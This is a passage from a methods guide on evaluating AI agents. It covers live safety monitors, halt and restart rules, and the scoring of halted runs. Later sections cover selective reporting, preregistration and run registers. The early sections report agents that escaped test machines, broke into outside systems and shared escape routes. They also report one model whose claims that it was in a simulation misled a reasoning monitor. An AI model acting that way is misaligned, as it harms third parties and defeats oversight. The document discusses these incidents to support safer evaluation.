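None of these rules mentions a score. Otherwise, a developer that saw its model losing could use a safety concern as a pretext for optional stopping. A team could also talk itself out of halting a campaign that was going well, so the charter should make a halt the default whenever the evidence is unclear. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule for its most severe alerts. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If the monitor ranked the alert of 27 June as that severe, the rule would have led to a pause unless staff could show that it was a false alarm.

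The alarms have to be automatic. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a staged system in which fast detectors check everything the model writes and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough programs. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the suspicious activity. With another 30 minutes for assessment, a severe case should lead to a pause within about an hour.

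Both companies tested their new monitors on known incidents. OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic says that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own cases. These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence about attacks that nobody has seen yet. Anthropic also found a weakness in a different set of monitors, which review a model's reasoning after the run. They would have missed one incident because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation, which convinced them that nothing real was at stake. A monitor should therefore judge what an agent does as well as how it explains itself. Simple rules about network traffic are hard to sway with explanations, and network traffic gave away the agent at AISI.

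Precautions taken before the campaign reduce the number of alarms. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to block internet access by default, to verify the block before every evaluation, and to confirm that each task has a solution. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which may be false. The team can do all of this during the pilot, while it can still read everything. It should also use the pilot to measure how often the monitor raises false alarms, since each one may mean losing a run.

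### What the team learns, and who restarts

During a pause, the evaluation team should receive a fixed message that the safety monitor has paused the campaign and nobody should change anything. The message should not identify the agent that caused the alarm or describe what it did. The rules pause both agents together so that the pause itself doesn't reveal which one was responsible. When the monitor ends a single run, the progress display should count it as finished, because separate counts of halted runs could suggest which agent was more capable or more often stuck. The real reason the run ended goes into the encrypted record.

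Blinding must never delay a warning to someone the agents may have harmed. The person on call should be free to tell victims, providers and the authorities whatever they need to know. If the evaluation team hears about the incident, it should respond as it would if it had accidentally seen a score.

Restarting involves two separate decisions. The first is whether it is safe to continue, and someone outside the evaluation team who understands what went wrong should make it. OpenAI's agents regained internet access by another route on 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed, which shows the danger of restarting too soon. OpenAI later checked and restarted its paused workloads one by one, and it is now specifying who may stop an activity and who may approve restarting it.

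The second decision is whether runs from before and after the pause still belong to the same test, and the frozen plan should settle it. If the repair affects only the monitor, the harness can continue down the shuffled list. If it changes the prompt or what the agents can access, the agents may behave differently. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions that accompany its public products. For A and B, a repair that changes the prompt or access should count as a change of model under the continuation rule.

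### When halts remove successes

Even when the scores are hidden from the monitor, its halts can bias the comparison. Suppose agent A would succeed in 520 of 1,000 runs and agent B in 470 of 1,000. The abilities that help A repair software might also help it escape its test machine, so suppose the monitor halts a tenth of A's would-be successes, none of its failures and none of B's runs. If the 52 halted runs count as failures, A scores 46.8% and falls just behind B's 47.0%. If the analyst drops them, A scores 49.4%, still below the 52.0% it would have scored without the halts.

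Dropping halted runs can also bias a score upward. In OpenAI's evaluation, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These were 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, where they shared ways out of the test environment. At AISI, some faulty prompts had led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, though agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. These cases suggest that agents often go out of bounds because they are stuck. If the monitor halts a tenth of A's 480 failures instead, counting the halted runs as failures gives the correct 52.0%, while dropping them gives 54.6%.

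The topics on a message board are only a rough guide to which runs did harm, and OpenAI's evaluation was exceptionally hard, so an evaluator of A and B cannot know in advance whether her own results will be biased up or down. She can still calculate the lowest possible score by counting every halted run as a failure, and the highest by counting every one as a success. These limits are 46.8% and 52.0% in the first example, and 52.0% and 56.8% in the second. Both ranges include the 52% that A would have scored without a monitor.

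The range is useful only if halts are rare. Nine of the ten affected runs at AISI were among the 43 by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If a live monitor had halted all ten, the range would have been 21 points wide for Mythos 5's score and three points wide for GPT-5.6 Sol's. The range for the difference between their scores would have been 24 points wide, before accounting for chance. For A and B, the plan's 2% limit on missing runs also suits halted runs.

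For the main score, she should count halted runs as failures, because an agent that attacks other people's computers has not done the assigned job. A halted run that would have ended with a stolen answer would not have been a legitimate success. As with cheating, she should not repeat only the halted runs, but she can rerun both agents on all the affected tasks in a more secure environment and report those scores separately.

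In a test for dangerous capabilities, counting a halted run as a failure would hide the most important evidence. An agent that breaks into a real company has shown that it can do so, even if it was stopped before finishing its exercise. The report should give the upper limit of the score and describe what the agent had achieved when the monitor stopped it.

### Reporting a halted campaign

For each halt, the report should give the time, the rule that triggered it, who confirmed it and what the evaluation team knew at that moment. It should also list how many runs each agent completed, how many the monitor ended and how many never started. If the campaign resumed, the report should say who approved the restart and what had changed.

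Suppose the monitor halted 12 of A's 1,000 runs and three of B's. If halted runs count as failures, A scores 51.0% and B 46.9%, a lead of 4.1 points. If all of A's halted runs would have succeeded and none of B's, the lead would be 5.3 points, and in the opposite case it would be 3.8. The evaluator should publish all three figures with the usual interval for chance variation. If the halt ended the campaign early, the usual cut-off at the first incomplete task applies, and she should say how many tasks she had planned.

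The report should include harmful acts even if the campaign was only meant to measure software repair. AISI's account gives the number of runs, the number affected and the split between models, so readers can work out rates. The first account should be cautious about the models' motives. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written. It also had to add the fourth incident. An early report should therefore identify which transcripts were searched, and leave out explanations until someone, preferably an outside investigator, has tested them. METR and the research organisation Redwood Research published their own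 report on OpenAI's case, and Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR to investigate all four of its incidents.

### Teams too small for two roles

A team of two or three people cannot keep separate safety staff on duty around the clock during a campaign that runs for days. But a program does most of the watching, and a colleague from another project can fill the second role by answering alarms. Two small teams can do this for each other. If nobody is available at night, the program can pause everything until morning. Pausing delays the campaign but does not bias the scores, provided that the harness can resume interrupted runs from saved states.

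Monitoring also adds computing costs. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored, with large differences between workloads. At that rate, a campaign costing $3,000 would need another $600. Costs may differ for outside evaluators, because OpenAI's system relies partly on access to the inside of its models, which they usually lack. A campaign like the one for A and B can manage with less monitoring, since software repair rarely needs the open internet and a list of permitted addresses with an automatic halt costs almost nothing.

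Someone working alone should give up some of the blinding before she gives up the monitoring. She can leave the monitoring to the program and open only the transcripts that set off an alarm. She will learn very little about a five-point lead from fifteen transcripts out of 2,000. She should list the ones she opened and decide later retries and exclusions by the rules she wrote beforehand. If she cannot seal off the test machines and has no automatic halt, she should not run agents that can attack other systems, whether or not she hides the scores.

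## Selective reporting and the records that reveal it

The rules so far govern one campaign while it is running. They do not stop a developer from completing ten sound campaigns and publishing only the best one, or from running one campaign and then choosing the most flattering way to describe it. Every published number may be correct, but readers draw the wrong conclusions because they do not know how many other results the developer could have reported.

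### Choices made after the results

Forms of selective reporting differ in what the developer chooses after seeing results. The table shows how the developer of agent A could favour it without changing any scores.

| Chosen afterwards | What A's developer does | What readers would need |
|---|---|---|
| Model variant | Tests ten versions of A and publishes the best score | The other nine scores |
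| Benchmark | Runs six benchmarks and publishes the three that A wins | The other three |
| Harness | Tries A in several harnesses and B in one | Every combination of agent and harness |
| Run | Repeats the whole campaign and publishes the better pass | Both passes |
| Measure | Reports tasks solved at least once in five runs, because A leads on that | The average over all runs |
| Analysis | Drops tasks or changes the test until p falls below 0.05 | The planned analysis |

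Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer has reported its results selectively. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues looked at system cards that some of the largest companies had recently published with new models. The companies wrote very little about why they had picked their benchmarks or whether they had run others, and they justified their choice mainly by the benchmarks' popularity. A reader of the cards could not tell whether the companies had hidden bad results.

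The choice of comparison can matter as much as any choice in the table. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) studied automated searches for better harnesses. For one language model, on a benchmark about the biology of ageing, the search found two harnesses that raised accuracy from 20% to about 54%. But a program that always gave the same answer would have scored 53.9%, and neither harness was detectably better than that. Xu and Chen report both comparisons, but they could have left out the second without making a false statement.

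### The best of ten equal variants

Suppose A's developer has ten equally good variants and tests each once on 200 tasks. If they succeed about half the time, each score has a standard error of 3.5 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best variant's score will be too high by an average of 1.54 × 3.5, or 5.4 points, which is more than A's lead over B.

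| Equal variants tested | Expected excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 5.4 points |
| 20 | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 8.8 points |

When a developer reports only the best-scoring variant, the first few variants tried account for most of the inflation in the score. The developer can therefore gain several points without a huge search, and a team that tries four or five versions may not consider this a search.

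These figures assume that luck affects each variant independently. Variants that attempt the same 200 tasks share part of their luck, because an easy set of tasks raises every score. If half the variance is shared, the excess for ten variants falls to 3.8 points.

Real variants usually differ, and picking the best one is ordinary product development. If the variants' true success rates also have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the best of ten will score about 7.6 points above the average, and half of that lead will be real. The developer has found a better agent, but its score is still about 3.8 points too high. The developer can correct this by testing the chosen variant again on new tasks and publishing only the new score.

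Choosing among analyses raises the false-positive rate. If two models are equally good and an analyst tries ten independent analyses, each with a 5% false-positive rate, she has a 40% chance of finding at least one significant difference. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed language models and vote for the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes an undisclosed policy that let a small group of providers test several models in private and report only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries in the period the paper covers.

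The Bradley–Terry model assumes that votes are an unbiased sample, which is false if providers withdraw the variants that did badly. In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also placed several private variants on the real site, and report that submitting more variants can give a systematic advantage even when the models are identical.

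If ten identical variants each collect 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, each score has a standard error of about six points, and the best score will be about ten points too high by luck. Most of a 100-point gain would therefore have to come from real differences in how voters rate the variants. A provider that releases a variant voters prefer has a better-liked model, but it had ten chances to find one, while a rival may have had only one chance.

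The site's operators disputed the paper, telling the news site TechCrunch in 2025 that a provider is not treated unfairly just because another chooses to submit more models for testing. That is a fair answer to the charge of favouritism if every provider can test as many variants as it likes. But the bias would remain, because equal access would inflate everyone's scores, especially those of the companies with the most variants to test. The operators could remove the part of this inflation due to luck by scoring a released model only on votes cast after its release. They could also show how many variants its provider had tested.

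### Two harnesses and two published scores

The choice of harness can change a score greatly without misleading anyone, as long as readers see every result. Suppose a model solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks in a standard harness used for all models, and 95% in a second harness that uses the model developer's own features for managing context (the text a model can take into account at one time).

Both scores are reasonable measures. The first compares models under the same conditions, and the second shows what this model can do with its maker's own software. Only the second would support a claim that the model has nearly mastered the benchmark. To compare the 95% with a rival model, a reader would need the rival's score with its own maker's software. If the developer publishes both scores and names the harnesses, readers can see that 35 points depend on the harness. METR's three time horizons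 for GPT-5.6 Sol were useful for the same reason.

### Plans that limit the choice

PREP-Eval, the protocol by Carro and colleagues, divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. At the end of the third phase, before full data collection, the evaluator submits her plan to a repository that records the date. At the end of the sixth, she adds a final report that must explain every departure from the plan, and anyone with both documents can compare them to see what changed.

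In the early phases, the evaluator has to write down what the evaluation is for, which limits her later choices. If the purpose is to choose an agent that will repair software unattended, she should measure the average success of single attempts. It would then be hard for her to switch to "solved at least once in five" without explaining why the purpose had changed. She also has to justify each benchmark in the design phase, and it is harder to choose a benchmark for its score if nobody has run it yet.

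Carro and colleagues consider departures from the plan completely acceptable if the evaluator can explain them clearly. This makes the protocol easy to adopt but leaves room for selective reporting. In the analysis phase, the evaluator first explores the data for unexpected patterns and adjusts the analysis plan, and only then runs the planned analysis. If she explores the real scores of A and B, she will know which adjustments help A. She can avoid this problem by exploring data with scrambled labels, or by running the planned analysis first and marking everything else as later work.

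Their examples do not test whether the protocol works, because five of the six apply it to existing studies and the sixth is hypothetical. Vaccaro cites early evidence from outside AI that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This would be expected if preregistration reduces selective reporting, though careful researchers may also be more likely to preregister.

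Vaccaro's proposal, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, focuses on choices that readers can't see in a finished paper. In her template, she asks researchers for exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, and the history of the pilot. A researcher who tried fifteen prompts before settling on one should say so in the plan. The search may have been legitimate, but the chosen prompt may also have been the one that produced the expected result.

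For A and B, the entry could read, "We tried fifteen prompts on 40 pilot tasks and chose the one with the highest average success rate across both agents." Readers can then judge whether that rule favours either agent. If the evaluator had instead chosen the prompt that gave A its largest lead over B, the comparison would favour A even if she followed the plan exactly afterwards.

The template treats robustness checks the same way. Researchers list every prompt, model and setting they intend to try, then report all of them. Agreement among three models is good evidence if the plan named those three, but much weaker evidence if the researcher tested six. A plan can also contain branches. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researcher adds 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and switches to harder questions from a reserve if it is above 90%. The design then depends on the pilot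 results, but it follows a rule that readers can check.

A selection rule can be better than a fixed list when the evaluator does not yet know what material she will find. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audits published claims about models that developers have shrunk to make them cheaper to run. Its plan fixed the words that would bring a claim into the audit and the formulas for judging it before anyone calculated the statistical power behind a claim, so the auditors could not pick claims for making a striking headline. An evaluator could choose benchmarks the same way, for instance by including every public software-repair benchmark that meets stated conditions on a stated day.

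NIST AI 800-2, the US draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, is voluntary, and NIST took comments on its initial public version until 31 March 2026. One response, Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, describes the draft's first two practices as defining clear objectives and then selecting benchmarks that meet them. This order discourages evaluators from choosing benchmarks by their scores, provided they also record when they wrote the objectives. The response recommends that NIST treat reliability as an objective alongside accuracy. If every report had to include both, developers would have less freedom to pick a measure after seeing the results. The NAAIMES guide does not cover the interpretation of results, so it offers little help with wording claims.

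### A register of every run

A plan states what should happen. A run register, the complete list of runs started and what became of each, records what did happen. For A and B, the harness should add an entry the moment an attempt starts, before anyone could know its outcome. Nobody should be able to delete an entry. Each one needs at least:

- a serial number, the agent, the task and the number of the attempt;
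- the model version, and the hashes of the prompt and the harness;
- the start and end times, and how the attempt ended;
- whether the main analysis includes the attempt and, if not, which written rule excludes it;
- the serial number of any attempt that replaced it, and the hash of the transcript.

Readers can then check whether the register accounts for every planned run. Suppose 1,000 runs of A were planned and the register lists 1,019 attempts, 997 valid and 22 invalid. Nine of the invalid attempts belong to three runs that failed all three attempts permitted by the continuation rule, so those runs are missing. Each of the other 13 should have a replacement among the valid attempts. The 997 valid runs and three missing runs account for all 1,000. If a serial number is absent or an excluded attempt cites no rule, the evaluator needs to explain why.

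*LLM Judges as Raters*, a study of models that mark essays, provides accounts of this kind. Its 110,571 recorded calls consist of 84,373 for the main tests, 12,873 for planned side checks and pilots, and 13,325 for work added after registration. It also explains one stray call, which finished 95 seconds after the provider had begun to withdraw a model and is excluded from the analysis. This detail would be tedious in the main text of a paper, but including it in an appendix takes little effort because the harness collects it automatically.

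The plan can also limit in advance how many runs may be replaced. *EnvOS* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer while its contents change. It allows two replacements in each cell of the design and six in each block of runs, and only for faults such as a provider's failure to answer. The researchers decide whether a run is valid before they look at its outcome, and a valid run that reaches its action limit counts as a failure. One set of blocks used no replacements. Evaluators who have to publish the number of replacements will consider each one more carefully.

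A register of runs cannot reveal a campaign that the evaluator leaves out, so she also needs a list of every variant, benchmark and campaign she started. *Knowing the Store* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, includes such a list for its plans. Each entry gives the hash of a frozen plan, the date it was frozen, what it covered and what happened. Most of the listed predictions held, but in one case two held and a check failed, and the list includes that failure along with the successes. Provider invoices are a useful cross-check. If a developer reports one campaign that should have cost $3,000 and the invoice shows $30,000, an auditor can ask what the other $27,000 paid for.

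### Claims worded before the results

A report can include every result and still describe them in a biased way. If system A leads system B by five points with a p-value of 0.08, one author might write that A "tends to outperform" B and another that the two are "comparable". Evaluators can avoid choosing the wording after they see the results by writing the possible conclusions before the campaign.

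| Result | Sentence in the report |
|---|---|
| The interval lies entirely above zero | "A solved more of these tasks than B." |
| The interval lies entirely below zero | "B solved more of these tasks than A." |
| The interval includes zero | "This campaign did not establish which agent is better." |
| More than 2% of either agent's runs are missing | "This campaign is inconclusive." |

The third sentence contains no claim that the agents are equally good, because an interval from −0.5 to 10.5 points is compatible with a large lead for A. To claim equality, she would have to state beforehand the largest difference she would treat as negligible, and plan enough tasks to rule out a larger one.

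Panossian's study of program-writing fixed its permitted sentences this way, and *EnvOS* freezes its interpretation templates along with its tasks and analyses. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* set out one decision rule as a complete formula before the first compressed model existed, and it reports whatever the formula returns.

A plan written in words can leave more room for interpretation than one written as a formula. For *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli planned to test whether model judges could match the accuracy of a second trained human marker. The best judge did so on one of four sets of essays. Sunkavalli had not specified whether success meant one set or most of them, so the result could have counted as either a pass or a failure. The paper discloses both readings and adopts the stricter one, under which the hypothesis failed.

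Another episode in that study shows a bias that a good plan does not prevent. The planned test suggested that a general impression influences the separate marks of model judges more than those of trained humans. The result cleared its threshold by only 0.016 on a correlation scale. An independent reviewer objected that the models and the humans had marked different exams. Sunkavalli then collected 7,700 more scores on the same exams, and the result reversed. The paper acknowledges that the extra check came after the first result was known, and that a clear failure might not have prompted it. Running the extra check was right, but if only welcome or surprising results receive extra checks, the published record will be biased even though every check is sound. A dated log of checks and the reasons for them at least lets readers see the pattern.

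### How to prove a date

All of these records depend on the plan having come before the results, which a hash alone does not show. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a study of how interruptions affect a model's work on long tasks, uses eleven hashed plans and notes that a hash proves that a document has not changed since someone computed the hash, but not when that was. The study relies on a version-control repository for the order of events. The repository stores each saved version, or commit, with a date from the author's computer, whose clock anyone can set back.

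*LuthorSQL* (2026), which presents a model that turns questions into database queries, likewise describes its commit times as the researchers' own records, not an external timestamp. The plans were private files in their development repository. For one test, they committed the plan at 00:12 and the first result at 00:19. Seven minutes is enough if the test was ready to run, but readers have to trust the researchers about the order. For another test, the plan and the result first entered the repository together. The researchers disclose this and say they will use an outside registry in future.

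An evaluator can easily get an outside timestamp for her plan by submitting its hash to a registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF), which records the time of submission. She can keep the plan private until the campaign is over. When she releases it, anyone can check whether its hash matches the registered one.

Uploading a plan only after data collection does not establish when it was frozen. Sunkavalli uploaded a copy to OSF at that stage, and explains that its match with the earlier hash shows only that the text is identical.

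*What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of programs that detect unusual graphs, registered hashes with OSF at four milestones in October 2026. The first registration fixed the plan before anyone had inspected the combined results for the newly added detectors, and the last recorded the final results of the first version. Between milestones, the researchers committed amendments to a private repository within minutes, and logs recorded the time of every job. An outsider can verify the four registration dates but has to rely on private records for the order of events between them.

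| Evidence | What it shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A hash | The plan has not changed since someone computed the hash | When that was |
| A commit in the evaluator's own repository | The order of events according to her records | Whether she altered the records |
| An outside timestamp | The plan existed by that time | Whether results already existed, and whether there were other plans |
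| A timestamp earlier than the release of the tested model | The plan existed before the public could run the test | Whether there were other plans |

People often overlook a gap in the third row. An evaluator could run the campaign first, then write and register the plan before announcing the results, and the plan's timestamp would still be genuine. Usage records from the model's provider would reveal this because they show when the runs took place. Outside review also makes this risky for her because, as Carro and colleagues point out, reviewers who can ask for changes to a registered plan may commit her to an experiment she did not run.

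A timestamp also cannot show that no other plan exists. The evaluator could register ten plans, each with a different analysis, and reveal only the one that gives a significant result. If the agents are equally good and the analyses are independent, she again has a 40% chance of finding such a result, and it will appear to be properly preregistered. The registries AsPredicted and OSF make this harder. AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and OSF makes registrations public when their embargo ends. A determined cheat can still spread the plans over several registries or accounts. A reader can reasonably ask the evaluator for a signed statement listing every plan she registered for the campaign, since a false statement is harder to excuse than an omission.

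### Registering a study for a model that does not exist yet

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Maria Thomas, Kristina Gligorić and Nihar Shah, of Johns Hopkins and Carnegie Mellon universities, propose a protocol that avoids the question of whether results already existed. Researchers use current models to settle their procedure, then register it with a rule for which future models qualify. They run the study on the first qualifying model released. The rule must be precise enough for an outsider to apply, so that researchers can't skip an inconvenient model. It should specify the eligible model families, any limits on price or quality, and what happens if the model's answers are unusable.

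The team tested the protocol on two questions with known answers. In the first, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by a human or an AI. The team assumed all of them were human-written, since they predate the public release of capable language models. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day was lower in calories. The later day should be lower about half the time. The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on models from four companies. It counted a combination as a successful manipulation if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the later day at least 53% of the time.

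On the reviews, 17 of 23 successful manipulations (73.9%, 95% interval 54–88%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 on the diaries (72.7%, 95% interval 58–84%). These figures are imprecise because there were so few cases. In the team's preregistered trial, six of seven manipulations failed on the first new model. Even if the researcher deliberately registered the most promising manipulation, at least 60% failed. With models from only one company, at least 50% failed.

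For comparison, across all the usable results the team published, only about 12% of combinations crossed the threshold on the reviews and about 24% on the diaries. A combination picked at random would therefore have failed on the next model about 88% of the time on the reviews and 76% on the diaries. A manipulation that had worked once was about twice as likely as a random one to work again on the reviews, and hardly more likely on the diaries. So the protection comes mainly from allowing the researcher only one try on the new model, and less from manipulations being especially fragile.

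The thresholds are also low. A fair coin would give at least 53 heads in 100 tosses 31% of the time. The team calculated that a result on the diaries would have to reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two of the 44 manipulations did. The experiment is therefore better evidence about small shifts than about the strong false findings that a determined researcher would look for.

The protocol did not appear to hide real effects. When the team added an effect of known size to the diary data, testing the next model confirmed it about as often as retesting the same model. The wait for the next qualifying model was also short, with a median of 10.3 days from a random day in the study period.

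Waiting for a new model without registering a plan would give less protection. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be manipulated by at least one of the 11 combinations, so a researcher free to try them all would often have found one that worked.

An evaluator who has to choose between A and B this month can't use the protocol, because both agents already exist. It suits broader claims, such as that a new harness improves coding agents in general or that a certain grader is reliable. Anyone using it would also have to disclose any access to the new model before its release, since companies often give outside testers early access. For A and B, the evaluator can come closest to the protocol by registering the plan first and having someone else write the tasks afterwards.

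### Cost, rigidity and plans that nobody checks

Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and his colleagues, who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that cheap experiments need preregistration most, because nothing else discourages researchers from trying settings until one works. The cost argument is weak anyway for a large agent campaign. A few days of planning adds little to a campaign that costs thousands of dollars, and the evaluator has to make most of the decisions in the plan at some point. According to Carro and colleagues, UK AISI has said that it uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations.

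They advise against using their protocol for work on very short deadlines, for pure exploration, and for routine evaluations with settled methods. The last exception is too broad when a developer tests its own product. Settled methods leave no choice of analysis, but the developer can still test ten variants and publish results for only one, so it should keep a register even if it writes no plan.

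Rigidity is a more serious concern, because a plan can turn out to be wrong. Vaccaro concedes that strict adherence will sometimes force researchers to report an analysis they now consider inferior. They can report the better one beside it, as the evaluator of A and B would after discovering a grader fault. Departing from the planned procedure can have worse consequences. Xu and Chen registered the last of their four studies with OSF, but failed to commit one set of hashes before the first call of the replication stage. They recorded the lapse only after the results were known, so they present the whole study as descriptive rather than as a test of their hypotheses. The penalty looks harsh, since nothing suggests that the lapse changed a score, but if researchers could excuse such lapses after seeing the results, they would probably excuse more of them when the results were good.

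Preregistration doesn't have to prevent exploration, because it restricts only what the evaluator may present as a planned test. If she notices after unblinding that A is much better on tasks with long files, she should report this and say that she found it by exploring the results. She can then test the idea on new tasks with long files. If she confirms it there, the finding will be far more convincing than one she pretends to have predicted.

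The most damaging objection is that nobody may compare the plan with the report. Vaccaro argues that publishing code is not enough, because reviewers with tight deadlines are unlikely to test other settings. The same reviewers are unlikely to read a forty-page plan line by line. An unread plan may even do harm, because the word "preregistered" makes a paper more credible even when nobody has checked that it followed its plan. Thomas and colleagues similarly argue that checklists have had limited effect because they rely on self-reporting.

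The evaluator can reduce the work of checking by automating some of it. In *EnvOS*, the program that starts runs compares the current files with the registered hashes and stops if any have changed. A short script could also compare her run register with the plan and list every planned run that is missing. To make the remaining checks easier, she can publish one table that gives each planned test, its result and any departure from the plan, as *LLM Judges as Raters* does for its hypotheses, including those that failed. A customer or journal that relies on the evaluation can then pay someone to spend an afternoon comparing that table with the registered plan.
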